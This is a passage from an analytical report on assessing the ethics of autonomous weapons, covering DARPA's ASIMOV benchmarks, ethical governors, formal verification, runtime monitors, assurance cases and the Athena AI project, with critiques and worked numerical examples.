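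| Variance in scenario 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Variance in scenario 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Shares of the variance | 0.74 and 0.26 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
| Entropy | 0.576 | 0.500 |
| Weight | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Scenario 1 scores 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4, or 9.94. Scenario 2 scores 0.54 × 8 + 0.46 × 10, or 8.92. The method therefore ranks scenario 1 as the better one for using the weapon, even though the weapon does much worse on proportionality there. The figures come from 1,200 random samples used in place of a simulator, so they illustrate the arithmetic but are not evidence about real weapons.

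The formula seems to have the opposite of its intended effect. According to the paper, a measure should get less weight if its variance is similar for every option, because it then does little to distinguish them. But entropy is highest when the shares are equal, so the formula gives such a measure more weight. If the variance of force protection had been 4 in both scenarios, for example, its entropy would have risen to 0.693 and its weight from 0.54 to 0.58.

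The purpose is also questionable for ethics. The paper gives the example of casualties that stay high in every military scenario, and argues that they should get less weight because they vary little. This makes sense for choosing between options. If two attacks would each kill 50 civilians, the deaths give no reason to prefer one attack to the other, but they may be a strong reason to reject both. A ranking can't reject every option unless someone adds a limit that each option has to meet.

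The result also depends on the units. Doubling every proportionality score would leave the shares and the weights unchanged, but scenario 2 would then have the higher score, 13.6 to 11.7. The method is supposed to prevent this by putting all measures on a scale from 0 to 1, with the commander's priorities built into the scale, but the averages in the example are as high as 15. The method also assumes that someone has already found acceptable measures of things like proportionality, which is the hardest part of the problem.

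A second version has an expert estimate the variance shares in advance, and gives a measure more weight the further the simulation departs from the estimate. In the example, the expert was nearly right about force protection but less accurate about proportionality, so force protection got a weight of 0.07 and proportionality 0.93, and scenario 2 scored higher, by 9.86 to 4.77. The paper takes this as evidence that human judgement should be part of the process. But the weight depends on the expert's error, which has little to do with how much proportionality matters. If the expert had predicted the shares for proportionality perfectly, its weight would have been zero. A third version compares the entropies of the measures, but with only two measures its formula always gives each a weight of one half.

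These faults matter more than they would in a tool that only helped testers find interesting missions, because the paper suggests that an autonomous weapon could also use the method in operation to work out the weights itself and decide whether to fire.

### What the teams have published

Little of the programme's work is public two years after the contracts. The most detailed results are the REBAR paper, the number-and-letter scale and the UNSW weighting method, while the other teams have mostly published statements of intent. None of these three results includes figures for coverage or repeatability, so outsiders can't tell whether any team reached the 80 and 68 per cent targets.

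In its January 2024 announcement, DARPA warned that teams would probably need its permission to publish, because their results might reveal how military systems perform. But in December 2024 it promised that the work would be public and that anyone would be able to use the tools. Little about the work is public so far, which may be due more to the need for permission than to a lack of results.

It isn't publicly known whether the second phase went ahead. DARPA's summary of the programme, *ASIMOV*, doesn't mention the phases. The budget request for fiscal year 2026, summarised in HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*, still included ethical benchmarks for autonomous military systems, but a request doesn't show that DARPA extended any contract. The REBAR paper of May 2026 contains no comparison with real sensor data, a main task planned for the second phase, but it could be first-phase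 work that took a while to publish. If the programme has kept to its schedule, both phases should end around now.

Duality AI (2025) announced that its Falcon simulator would serve both the CoVar and Kitware teams, which raises a smaller concern. Sharing a simulator saves money, but if Falcon renders fog or crowds badly, both benchmarks may contain the same error, and agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

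### Can ethics be scored?

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for limits on robotic weapons, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative". He argued that people develop moral character over a lifetime by making some bad decisions and learning from them. A machine can practise chess billions of times because the game has rules for deciding who has won, which ethics lacks for judging who has acted well. The New Republic adds that moral dilemmas are painful because they are hard to resolve, and that a system with nothing to lose and no sense of guilt doesn't face them as a person does.

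DARPA concedes much of this. T. J. Klausutis, the programme's manager, called its aims "wildly aspirational" and said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that the agency wasn't assuming a computer could capture ethics. She thought it would be useful to show more definitively whether one can.

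Asaro's argument is strong against the idea of a machine with a conscience, but a benchmark doesn't require the machine to have one. Testers can count how often a drone marks targets near civilians, and almost everyone agrees that this matters. The REBAR team learned something important about its quadrotor by counting. The argument is much more damaging to scores that add different values together, because choosing the weights is a moral judgement that the final number hides. The programme's results would be easier to defend if teams reported separate counts of specific failures and left the weighing to people accountable for it.

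Philosophers who bid unsuccessfully for the work had a more practical complaint. One told The New Republic that it was like a satirical headline for DARPA to pay Raytheon, now part of RTX, to work out the ethics of weapons that Raytheon would make. Asaro was less surprised because he thinks contractors set the ethical terms for their own weapons anyway. DARPA did plan for government testers to check the benchmarks independently, and one of the seven contracts went to a university. The New Republic also suggests that DARPA made small awards because its leaders may expect the research to fail, but this seems unlikely to be the reason, since the original announcement already anticipated several awards, with possible cuts after the first phase.

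In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Elke Schwarz (2026) argues that people should ask whether current choices are leading to a more violent future, instead of what would make instruments of violence comply with the law. DARPA's announcement gives her some support, because it describes quantitative standards as critical to wider acceptance of autonomy. A good score could therefore lead to the use of more autonomous weapons. A bad score could keep a dangerous weapon away from civilians, as *REBAR* recommends for its quadrotor, but a programme office would be free to ignore the score because DARPA isn't writing a formal standard.

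## Rules built into the weapon: ethical governors, formal proofs and runtime limits

Even 13 million simulated flights are only a sample of the situations a drone might encounter. Some engineers therefore write an ethical rule into the weapon's software and prove that the software obeys it in every case. This works well for some rules, but the proof covers only what the software does with the information it receives. That information comes from sensors and learned models, which can be wrong.

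### The ethical governor

The best-known design is the ethical governor, which sits between the software that orders an attack and the hardware that carries it out. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built it in 2009 with US Army funding. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

The governor stores its rules as logical conditions. One of them blocks an attack if two statements are both true:

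target identified AND target near a cultural landmark

Rules from the law of war stay in a permanent store, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. Rules of engagement go into a temporary store for each mission. Before an attack, the governor takes these steps:

1. It turns data from sensors and maps into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside a kill zone".
2. It checks every active prohibition. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack and reports the reason.
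3. It checks for an obligation to attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If there is none, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to others. If every option does too much harm, it blocks the attack.

Arkin's team demonstrated this with a simulated aircraft in two scenarios. In the first, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a kill zone, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the second, which Arkin later reused in his readiness scale for ASIMOV, a convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a 500-pound bomb and a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

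It allowed this because of a table that sets how much collateral damage is acceptable for each level of military necessity. Level 1 permits none, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. The team made up these values for the demonstration, but any governor of this kind needs a similar table, and a person has to fill it in. If an officer enters 5 instead of 2, the governor will permit high collateral damage without breaking any of its rules.

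The demonstration contained another, less obvious ethical choice. It treated buildings as safe if they were outside the bomb's radius for structural damage, which was 500 feet in the sample figures. The radius for harm to non-combatants was 2,000 feet in the same figures. People indoors are better protected than people outside, but someone ought to justify treating them as safe just beyond 500 feet.

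Two successful scenes also don't show that a governor always works. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) called the idea of a similar governor for robots appealing, but said nobody could be certain that it always chose the most ethical option. It isn't clear that the Pentagon ever planned to use Arkin's version. When the journalist Paul Hyman asked Arkin about this, Arkin said he would have to ask the Pentagon.

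### How a model checker works

Formal verification uses mathematics and logic to establish whether a system has a stated property. One common technique is model checking, in which a program starts from the system's first state, works out every state that could come next, and continues until it finds no new ones. If any state violates the property, the program prints the sequence of steps that led there.

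Suppose the software of the small attack drone keeps track of three things: its mode (searching, tracking, attacking or returning), whether it is inside its permitted area, and whether its operator has ordered it to stop. That makes 4 × 2 × 2, or 16, possible states. The rule is that the drone must never attack outside the area or after a stop order, so three of the 16 states break it.

In the first version of the software, the drone checks its position and its orders once, when it goes from tracking to attacking. Wind can blow it across the boundary at any time. The model checker finds this sequence:

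| Step | Mode | Position | Stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | searching | inside | none |
| 2 | tracking | inside | none |
| 3 | attacking | inside | none |
| 4 | attacking | outside | none |

Flight tests could easily miss this fault, because it appears only when a gust hits the drone near the boundary during the few seconds of an attack. The programmers change the software so that it repeats the check at every step. If the drone is outside the area or has a stop order, it switches to returning and stays in that mode. The checker can now reach only seven states, and none of them breaks the rule. Inside the area with no stop order, the drone can be in any of the four modes. In the other three combinations of location and stop-order status, it can only be returning.

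This result is stronger than any number of successful flights because it covers every possible order of events in the model. But the model assumes that the position reading is correct, that the stop order arrives, and that the check takes no time. If the real drone flies at 30 metres a second and checks ten times a second, it can go three metres past the boundary before the next check. An enemy who sends false satellite navigation signals might lead it a kilometre outside the boundary while its software still records it as inside. The checker has proved only that the drone never attacks while its software records it as outside.

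Each extra yes-or-no fact also doubles the number of possible states in a model, so ten more would take the drone's model from 16 states to 16,384. A checker can easily handle that many, but it could never list every image the camera might produce.

### Ranked rules for an uncrewed aircraft

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues have applied model checking to ethical choices. Their paper *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* describes Ethan, a programming language for the decision-making part of a civilian uncrewed aircraft. An Ethan program stores goals, plans, a ranked list of ethical concerns, and explicit beliefs, which are statements such as "the brakes have failed" that may be true or false.

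Arkin's governor forbids any attack that breaks a prohibition, while the Ethan program handles emergencies in which every option may violate an ethical concern. When the aircraft has no ordinary plan left, a separate planner suggests new ones and lists the concerns each might violate. Ethan picks the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If plans tie, it picks the one with the fewest violations.

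In one example, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. A higher rank means a more serious violation.

| Option | What it puts at risk (rank) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | the aircraft itself (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | the aircraft itself (1), a member of staff (3) |
| Continue straight on | an aircraft with people aboard (4) |

The program turns left.

The team ran its model checker on another emergency, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on and may match every attempt to avoid it. The checker explored every order in which the available plans could succeed or fail, and proved that whenever the program chose a plan that violated a concern, every untried plan violated one at least as serious. Each of the four proofs covered 54 states and took less than half a minute on a desktop computer. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*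 (2026) notes that the checker works on the code that runs in operation, so the proofs don't rely on a simplified copy of the program.

The proofs, however, assume that the aircraft's ordinary plans are already ethical and that its designers know every context in which it will operate. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the plans also reach the program with their ethical labels already attached. If the planner fails to detect the member of staff beside the runway, it will label a right turn as harmless to people, and the program will treat it that way. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) states in its summary that the program picks the most ethical plan only "to the best of its beliefs".

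The proofs also take the ranking as given. The printed code for the brake failure lists the ranks in reverse, with damage to the aircraft itself at 4 and a collision with the crewed aircraft at 1. Under the program's definition, those ranks would send it into the crewed aircraft. The reversal is probably a mistake in the listing, since the team reports that the program turned left. But a proof that the program follows its ranking would succeed with the ranks in either order.

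### When a proved rule gives a bad result

The 2015 robot study by Dennis and colleagues shows that a correct proof about a robot's beliefs doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A simulated robot shared a five-by-five grid with two people and a hole. At each step, each person had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The team proved that if the robot believed a person was in danger and believed it had a safe path to them, it never came to believe that the person had fallen in. They couldn't prove that nobody fell, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the person. A second tool calculated that one of the two people fell into the hole 72 per cent of the time, mainly because the robot's first move took it to a far corner.

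The team then tested the ethical component alone. It gave the component four possible actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. The checker proved that the component chose an action that left a person in the hole only when every other action did too. Testers could establish this as firmly with scenarios only by running all 65,536.

A rule can also be wrong without its designers noticing. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart-home program that had to get people out of a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, under which a harm may not be the means to a good result. The designers had given switching on the lights a small negative score because it uses electricity. People needed light to find their way out, so the program counted switching on the lights as a harmful means to a good end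 and refused to evacuate the house.

This example matters for weapons because military ethics often starts from the same principle. If a designer gave the deaths of a tank's crew a negative score, the rule as coded would forbid destroying the tank whenever those deaths were the means of stopping it. Dennis and Fisher recommend checking both that the software follows its rules and that the rules give acceptable results in specific scenarios. The second check raises the test oracle problem again, because someone has to know the right answer for each scenario.

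### A proved rule and an unreliable classifier

Suppose engineers prove that the drone never attacks a vehicle that its model classes as civilian. If the model wrongly classes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as armoured, and the drone sees 40 civilian vehicles on each of 50 flights, it will misclassify an average of two over the 50 flights, with an 86 per cent chance of misclassifying at least one. The drone could then destroy a bus without breaking the rule, because its software recorded the bus as a troop carrier.

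Arkin's team described accurate identification of targets in war as a major assumption of the work, and gave its governor a minimum certainty that each identification must reach. This minimum helps only if the certainty figure is reliable. The Air Force's overconfident experimental target recogniser would have met an 80 per cent minimum even though most of its identifications were wrong.

All such systems face the problem of turning continuous sensor readings into the discrete statements that logical rules need. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, point out that there are many ways to do this. "Near a cultural landmark" could mean within 50 metres or 500. The proof is equally valid for either distance, but the number of attacks the rule blocks could be very different.

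The proof doesn't cover recognition, so it isn't evidence that the drone won't kill civilians. It is still useful because it removes one source of failure and lets testers concentrate on the others. If the drone destroys a bus in a trial, the testers know that the attack rule worked as written and that the fault lies in what the drone recorded about the bus. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends designing for this from the start, by putting a system's main decisions in a component made of explicit rules.

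### Proofs about neural networks

Engineers can also try to prove something about the recognition model itself. The property they study most is local robustness. Take an image that the model classifies correctly and let every pixel value change by up to a small amount. The model is locally robust around that image if it gives the same answer for every image in this range:

for all x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε, class(x) = class(x₀)

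Here x₀ is the original image and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value.

A tiny network shows how the proof works. Suppose it has two pixel values, a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.3 and 0.5, and reports a target if its score passes 0.8. It calculates the score in two parts, each of which becomes zero if it would otherwise be negative:

- first part = a + b − 0.5
- second part = a − b
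- score = first part + second part

The first part can't exceed 0.6, and the second can't exceed 0.3. The quick method adds these limits to get a maximum of 0.9, which is above the threshold, so it can't prove that the total stays below the threshold. This maximum is too pessimistic because the first part is highest when b is high and the second when b is low, so they can't both reach their limits at once.

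The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If a is at least as large as b, the two parts add up to 2a − 0.5, which is at most 0.7. If a is smaller than b, the second part is zero, so the score is at most 0.6. The score is below 0.8 in both cases, which proves that no allowed change makes the network report a target.

Real verifiers work similarly. A "sound" method never approves a false property, though it may return "unknown". A "complete" method keeps splitting the problem into cases until it reaches a definite answer or runs out of time. Each part that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce more than a billion. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that this growth is inherent in the problem, not a defect of particular tools. It also warns that a failed attack doesn't prove robustness, so the adversarial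 searches in the Pentagon's guidebook can't replace verification.

Formal methods can now be applied to larger neural networks. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing AI cites a 2018 tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports guaranteed bounds for a network with 262,144 units in one hidden layer and about a billion weights. Splitting the work between two graphics processors cut the peak memory on each from about 27 gigabytes to 13.5. The paper also reports a completed proof for a standard image classifier that sorts small photographs into 100 classes.

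Size alone is a poor guide to which networks can be verified. The network with a billion weights had only one hidden layer, and bounds often loosen as a network gets deeper. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used the same splitting method on a much smaller network with six layers, the bounds differed by more than 700 units from those of the ordinary method. They were still sound, but bounds that loose would be useless for a score between 0 and 1. Another method produced exactly the same bounds as the ordinary one but saved less memory than splitting.

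Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. Verifiers can have bugs, and the competition gives a tool ten points for a correct answer but deducts 150 for a wrong one. The organisers also had to tighten their rules on rounding. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a score very close to the threshold can fall on either side of it. Rounding matters for a small drone, whose engineers may have rounded every parameter to make the model fit. They need to verify the compressed model that runs on the drone, and verify it again each time they retrain it.

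The proof's largest limitation is that it covers only very small changes to an image. If each colour value in a 32-by-32-pixel photograph of a truck can change by up to 1 per cent of its range, ordinary 8-bit colour allows about 10^2147 different images. That is far more than anyone could test, but they would all look the same to a person. A thin mist or a pole on the truck's load changes many pixels by much more than 1 per cent, so the proof doesn't cover the failures that testers were worried about.

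Testers can repeat the proof for 1,000 photographs of trucks, but the proofs don't cover trucks outside that sample. Local robustness is therefore good evidence that the drone can withstand tiny changes to an image, including changes made by an enemy. It provides little evidence about how often the drone will mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank in a new place.

### Runtime assurance

If engineers can't prove that a learned model behaves well, they can limit what happens when it doesn't. The Department of Defense describes one way to do this, called runtime assurance. A complex component, such as a learned model, runs most of the time, and a simpler, more dependable component can take over. A monitor selects between them from moment to moment.

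The learned software might search and steer while the monitor checks the drone's position, clock and radio link. If the drone gets too close to the boundary, the monitor makes the warhead safe and hands control to an ordinary autopilot that flies the drone home. Engineers can prove properties of the monitor because it is small and follows written rules, and they don't have to know why the learned software flew towards the boundary.

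The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the boundary of its permitted area. Suppose the drone flies at 30 metres a second and the monitor takes half a second to detect the problem and switch. The drone travels 15 metres in that time, and if it then banks at 45 degrees, it turns with a radius of about 92 metres. Allowing another 10 metres for navigation error, the monitor has to act about 117 metres from the boundary. In a permitted area of five kilometres by five, this puts about 9 per cent of the area off limits. A commander may well accept that loss, but testers have to measure the delay, the turn and the navigation error in wind and under jamming before anyone can rely on the margin.

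A monitor can also watch the recognition model. The department suggests checking whether the current image falls outside the range of the training data, whether the output is unlike anything the model produced in training, and whether a tiny change to the image would change the answer. These checks are much harder to get right than a boundary check. If the monitor wrongly raises the alarm on 5 per cent of good images, and the drone makes 60 independent checks in a flight, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will turn back for no reason. Troops would soon want to switch the monitor off. Making it less sensitive would solve that problem but let more real errors through.

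The department says testers have to verify that the monitor detects when the model is unreliable, that the system switches quickly to the fallback and back, that the fallback works, and that the parts don't interact harmfully. If the fallback is a person, testers also have to consider fatigue, attention and reaction time. The department acknowledges that this can make testing considerably more complicated. However, a monitor that limits the learned component may allow testers to simulate that component in less detail, provided they simulate the monitor accurately.

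A safe fallback is hard to find for some weapons. A search drone can go home, but if a ship's gun stops firing during a missile attack, the crew may die. A drone in the last second of its dive may have no time to turn away. Engineers therefore have to choose a fallback for each phase of the mission, which involves an ethical choice about whom it should protect.

### Which requirements suit this treatment

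A rule suits proof and monitoring if the software can measure reliably whether the rule applies.

| Rule | What the software has to know | What testers still have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only inside a set area | its position | navigation errors, including under jamming |
| Attack only before a set time | the time | clock errors, and how long an attack takes to finish |
| Stop on command | whether an order has arrived | how often and how quickly the order gets through |
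| Keep away from listed hospitals | its position and the list | missing or outdated entries, and aiming errors |
| Never attack anyone classed as a civilian | the class of each person | recognition errors in every expected condition |
| Never cause excessive civilian harm | the expected harm and the military advantage | nothing that settles the question without a human judgement |

The first three rules are good candidates for formal proof. Without a proof, testers would need almost 30,000 successful flights to show at 95 per cent confidence that the drone attacks outside its area less than once in 10,000 flights. With a proof, they can focus mainly on the navigation system, which they can check against a more accurate receiver without staging attacks. They still need some complete flights to confirm that the real drone matches the model.

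The stop command needs more care because it may not reach the drone. Engineers can add a rule that the drone must return if it loses contact for five seconds, which depends only on a clock and a radio signal. But an enemy could then send every drone home by jamming the link. Commanders would have a strong military reason to lengthen the delay or remove the rule, so the requirement should state who may do that.

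All of this also depends on access to the code, which contractors often refuse. A precise rule is still useful without that access. In *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues propose using formal ethical rules as the oracle for tests of systems whose workings testers can't see. For the drone, a program could read the record of every flight and automatically flag any attack outside the permitted area, though it would only cover the flights that took place.

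Proportionality doesn't suit formal proof because there is no agreed formula for it. Engineers can prove that a drone follows Arkin's table or a fixed ceiling on the number of people near the target, but neither is the legal test. A ceiling could still be useful if a person judges whether each strike below it is proportionate, though the drone's count may miss people inside a bus.

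## Assurance cases: arguing from evidence to an ethical claim

An assurance case is a written argument that explains why different kinds of evidence, taken together, support a claim about a weapon. For the small attack drone, a formal proof can establish whether the software obeys a stop order, but not whether the order will arrive or whether a tired soldier will send it. Radio tests, trials with soldiers, training records and officers' judgements each provide evidence about something the proof doesn't cover.

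A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the drone stops when its operator orders it to". Evidence is whatever supports a claim directly, such as a test report, a proof, a design record or a signed judgement. The argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is a good reason to believe a claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, the evidence or the argument.

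*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater. The evidence that the drone stops on command might be 100 successful stops on a test range.

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a drone that ignored an order in last month's exercise.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a faulty clock on the range.
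- An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the claim even if it is accurate. For example, nobody jammed the radio during the tests.

Most of the trouble with scenario tests is of the undercutting kind, because the results are accurate but cover the wrong conditions.

A case can also include questions that have no measurable answer. If officers disagree about whether a simulated strike was proportionate, the case can record their votes, their reasons and who made the final decision. A reviewer can then see that the claim depends on a disputed judgement, although the record doesn't establish that the strike was proportionate.

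### Where the practice comes from

Safety engineers developed the method after a series of disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. In the 1970s, a British committee found that detailed rules were not keeping workplaces safe (Graydon and Holloway, 2016, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*). Firms followed the rules without thinking, and the rules were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain therefore made operators identify their own hazards and justify their own precautions. The same reasoning suits learned models, because nobody has settled which tests are sufficient for them.

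Safety cases later spread to railways, cars, nuclear power and defence. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. The most common way of drawing one, Goal Structuring Notation, came from the University of York in the 1990s.

### The PRAISE pattern

In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) extended the method from safety to ethics. (Zoe Porter, the lead author, is not the Porter of the IDA roadmap.) Their template, PRAISE, starts from the claim that using a system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. They define "ethically acceptable" to mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system.

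Their example is an imaginary robo-taxi service in a city centre. A team would build its case as follows:

1. Define the system, its purpose and its context, including the streets where the taxis may drive and the usual traffic.
2. List the benefits to each group of people, with evidence of how likely and how large they are, and a plan to check that they continue.
3. List the hazards to each group in the same way, including lost privacy and lost income as well as injuries, and show how the team will control them.
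4. Check the effects on people's autonomy. The taxis must not manipulate or deceive anyone, should respond to things that the people affected consider important, and should operate with informed consent. People must also be able to stop a taxi that malfunctions.
5. Compare the resulting tables of benefits, risks and limits on autonomy to see whether the distribution is fair.
6. Give reviewers enough truthful, relevant and clear information to check all of this.

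The fifth step matters most because it directly supports the top claim. The team first removes any arrangement in which a group bears only risk, or gets minimal benefit and no compensation. For example, taxi drivers who lose their jobs should get retraining or other compensation. The team then checks that the service won't entrench existing inequalities. Finally, experts and representatives of the people affected discuss what remains. They go back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts, adjusting the plan until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. Porter, Habli and colleagues adapted this procedure from the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium.

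This step is very hard to apply to a weapon. The drone puts enemy soldiers at risk and gives them no benefit, so the template, read literally, would forbid its deployment. A team could count only people whom the law protects from attack, but villagers under the drone's flight path may also bear risk without benefit. A pacifist might welcome this result, but an army that wants to use the template would need a different top claim, such as that the drone's use will comply with the law of war and the five AI ethical principles.

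The earlier steps would still help. A team that has to list everyone at risk can't easily leave out civilians, whom Manual 5000.101 never mentions. But the template has no principle of responsibility, which comes first on the Pentagon's list. Porter, Habli and colleagues left it for a separate argument because of its legal complexity. They also acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure many of the things in the tables, such as psychological harm or limits on autonomy. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, PRAISE is now one of three parts of the BIG Argument, a larger template that also covers the safety of machine learning and autonomous systems.

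### The 2025 framework for the US Defense Department

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom worked for the CDAO, wrote a more general procedure for the US military in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). The procedure's top claim is that a system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes throughout its life "without introducing unacceptable risks".

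Separate reviews can miss faults that fall between them. A cybersecurity team might look for ordinary software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and neither would notice that an enemy could make the robot move dangerously by altering what its camera sees. A single argument that uses both teams' results is more likely to expose this problem. It could also save time, because developers wouldn't have to repeat tests for each office.

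The work has three phases. In the first, the drone's developers would describe the military need, the drone and its foreseeable misuse. They would then write the claims and decide what evidence each one needs and who will accept it. In the second, they would test the drone, fix the problems they find, check the fixes and repeat until the reviewers accept the whole case. In the third, which lasts as long as the drone is in service, they would monitor it, control changes such as retraining, and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever a new risk appears.

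Kapusta and colleagues define harm broadly, as an undesirable impact on individuals, property, the environment, society or the mission, which clearly includes the deaths of bystanders. But their framework doesn't limit how much harm is acceptable, prescribe test methods or assign roles. The ethical principles appear in its definition of the process but not in the top claim, so a programme has to write its own ethical claims beneath that one. A programme that defines the intended outcome as destroyed tanks and sets no limit on attacks against buses could follow every step and learn little about distinction.

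The definition of "assured" is also a weakness. A system is assured when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. Because this definition depends on what stakeholders believe, a persuasive but mistaken case could meet it just as a sound one could. Kapusta and colleagues left templates and worked examples to future work.

### A case that the operator can stop an attack in time

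PRAISE is a useful starting point for one of the drone's requirements. It holds that people who may have to intervene need enough time, knowledge and skill, and controls they can reach. The drone must also receive their order and carry it out.

The top claim "The operator can stop an attack in time" is too vague to check. A more specific version might be that one soldier supervising one drone, in the conditions listed in the drone's manual, can stop at least 90 per cent of the attacks that go wrong, and can do so before the drone is too close to turn away. The evidence in this table is invented.

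| Claim | Evidence | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| There is time to act | Flight records show at least 17 seconds between the start of an attack and the last moment to turn away | A target that appears from behind a building may leave five seconds |
| The soldier notices the fault and reacts in time | In a simulator, 24 soldiers caught 228 of 240 planted faults (95%) | The soldiers expected faults, which may be weeks apart in war |
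| The soldier knows the controls and can reach them | Training records, and a trial in the dark with gloves on | A software update may have moved the stop button |
| The order arrives | 980 of 1,000 orders got through on a weak radio link (98%) | An enemy may jam the link harder than the testers did |
| The drone obeys | A formal proof for the software, and hardware tests in which 999 of 1,000 orders worked (99.9%) | The tested hardware may differ from what the factory now delivers |

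If the claims about time and controls hold, the chance of stopping a bad attack is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.999, or 93 per cent, as long as testers measured each rate in cases where the earlier steps had succeeded. This is only three percentage points above the 90 per cent limit.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the soldier notices the faults. If the other two rates are correct, the top claim fails when soldiers catch fewer than 92 per cent of them. With only 24 soldiers, the margin of error around the 95 per cent figure is almost five percentage points, so the true rate could be 91 per cent even in the simulator. It would probably be lower in service, where faults are rarer.

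Better software could add only 0.1 percentage points to the result. The team would learn much more from longer trials with rarer faults, but at one fault per four-hour shift, 240 faults would take 960 hours in the simulator.

The case also applies only when each soldier supervises one drone. If soldiers who supervise four drones catch only 80 per cent of the faults, the total falls to 78 per cent. A commander who gives each soldier four drones can't rely on this case, even though the drones and their software are the same.

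### Athena AI

The best-documented military attempt to build ethical evidence into a project from the start is Australian. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes Athena AI, software that helps people decide whether they may attack a target. It warns the operator not to attack when it detects non-combatants, protected symbols such as those on hospitals, or signs of surrender or injury. Bornstein worked for the company that makes the software, and most of the other authors worked for the research centre that helped design its legal and ethical framework.

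The project began in 2018. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios in which people had to make difficult decisions based on limited intelligence, and outside experts reviewed them. In workshops, philosophers, lawyers and specialists in human performance then considered how software could support the law of war and the rules of engagement. They produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months in light of the model's performance and any changes in the law.

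The team also used a questionnaire called the Data Ethics Canvas to ask where its data came from, how they might be biased and what would happen if the software mislabelled something. The answers went into a risk matrix that lists each ethical risk, the action to reduce it, the person responsible and the deadline. The team reviews the matrix at every project milestone. The team can also trace each neural network to its training data, settings, results on unseen footage and the standard it had to pass.

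These records would be very useful in an assurance case because they show that the developers considered ethical risks early and that someone was responsible for each one. A reviewer could use them, for example, to check compliance with the Pentagon's "traceable" principle.

Roberson and colleagues don't show how well Athena AI works. They report no results for "improved ethical decision making", which the team made a core measure of success. They also give no figures on how often the software misses a person who is surrendering, or on whether operators make better decisions with it than without it. The next stage included independent tests of human performance.

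The missing error rates matter because operators may take the absence of a warning as permission to attack. Suppose the software detects 90 per cent of surrendering soldiers, and operators working alone recognise 95 per cent. If the operators stop looking for themselves and wait for a warning, more surrendering soldiers will die than before. If they keep looking just as carefully and their mistakes are independent of the software's, only one in 200 surrendering soldiers will go unrecognised. Testers can't determine which of these will happen from evidence that the design process was careful.

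No armed force appears to have published an ethical assurance case for a fielded weapon, though some may have classified ones. The published example of the ethics knowledge graph from DARPA's ASIMOV programme is for a simulated aircraft. The Responsible AI Toolkit helps teams collect evidence but does not require them to publish an argument.

### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the safety case had produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not".

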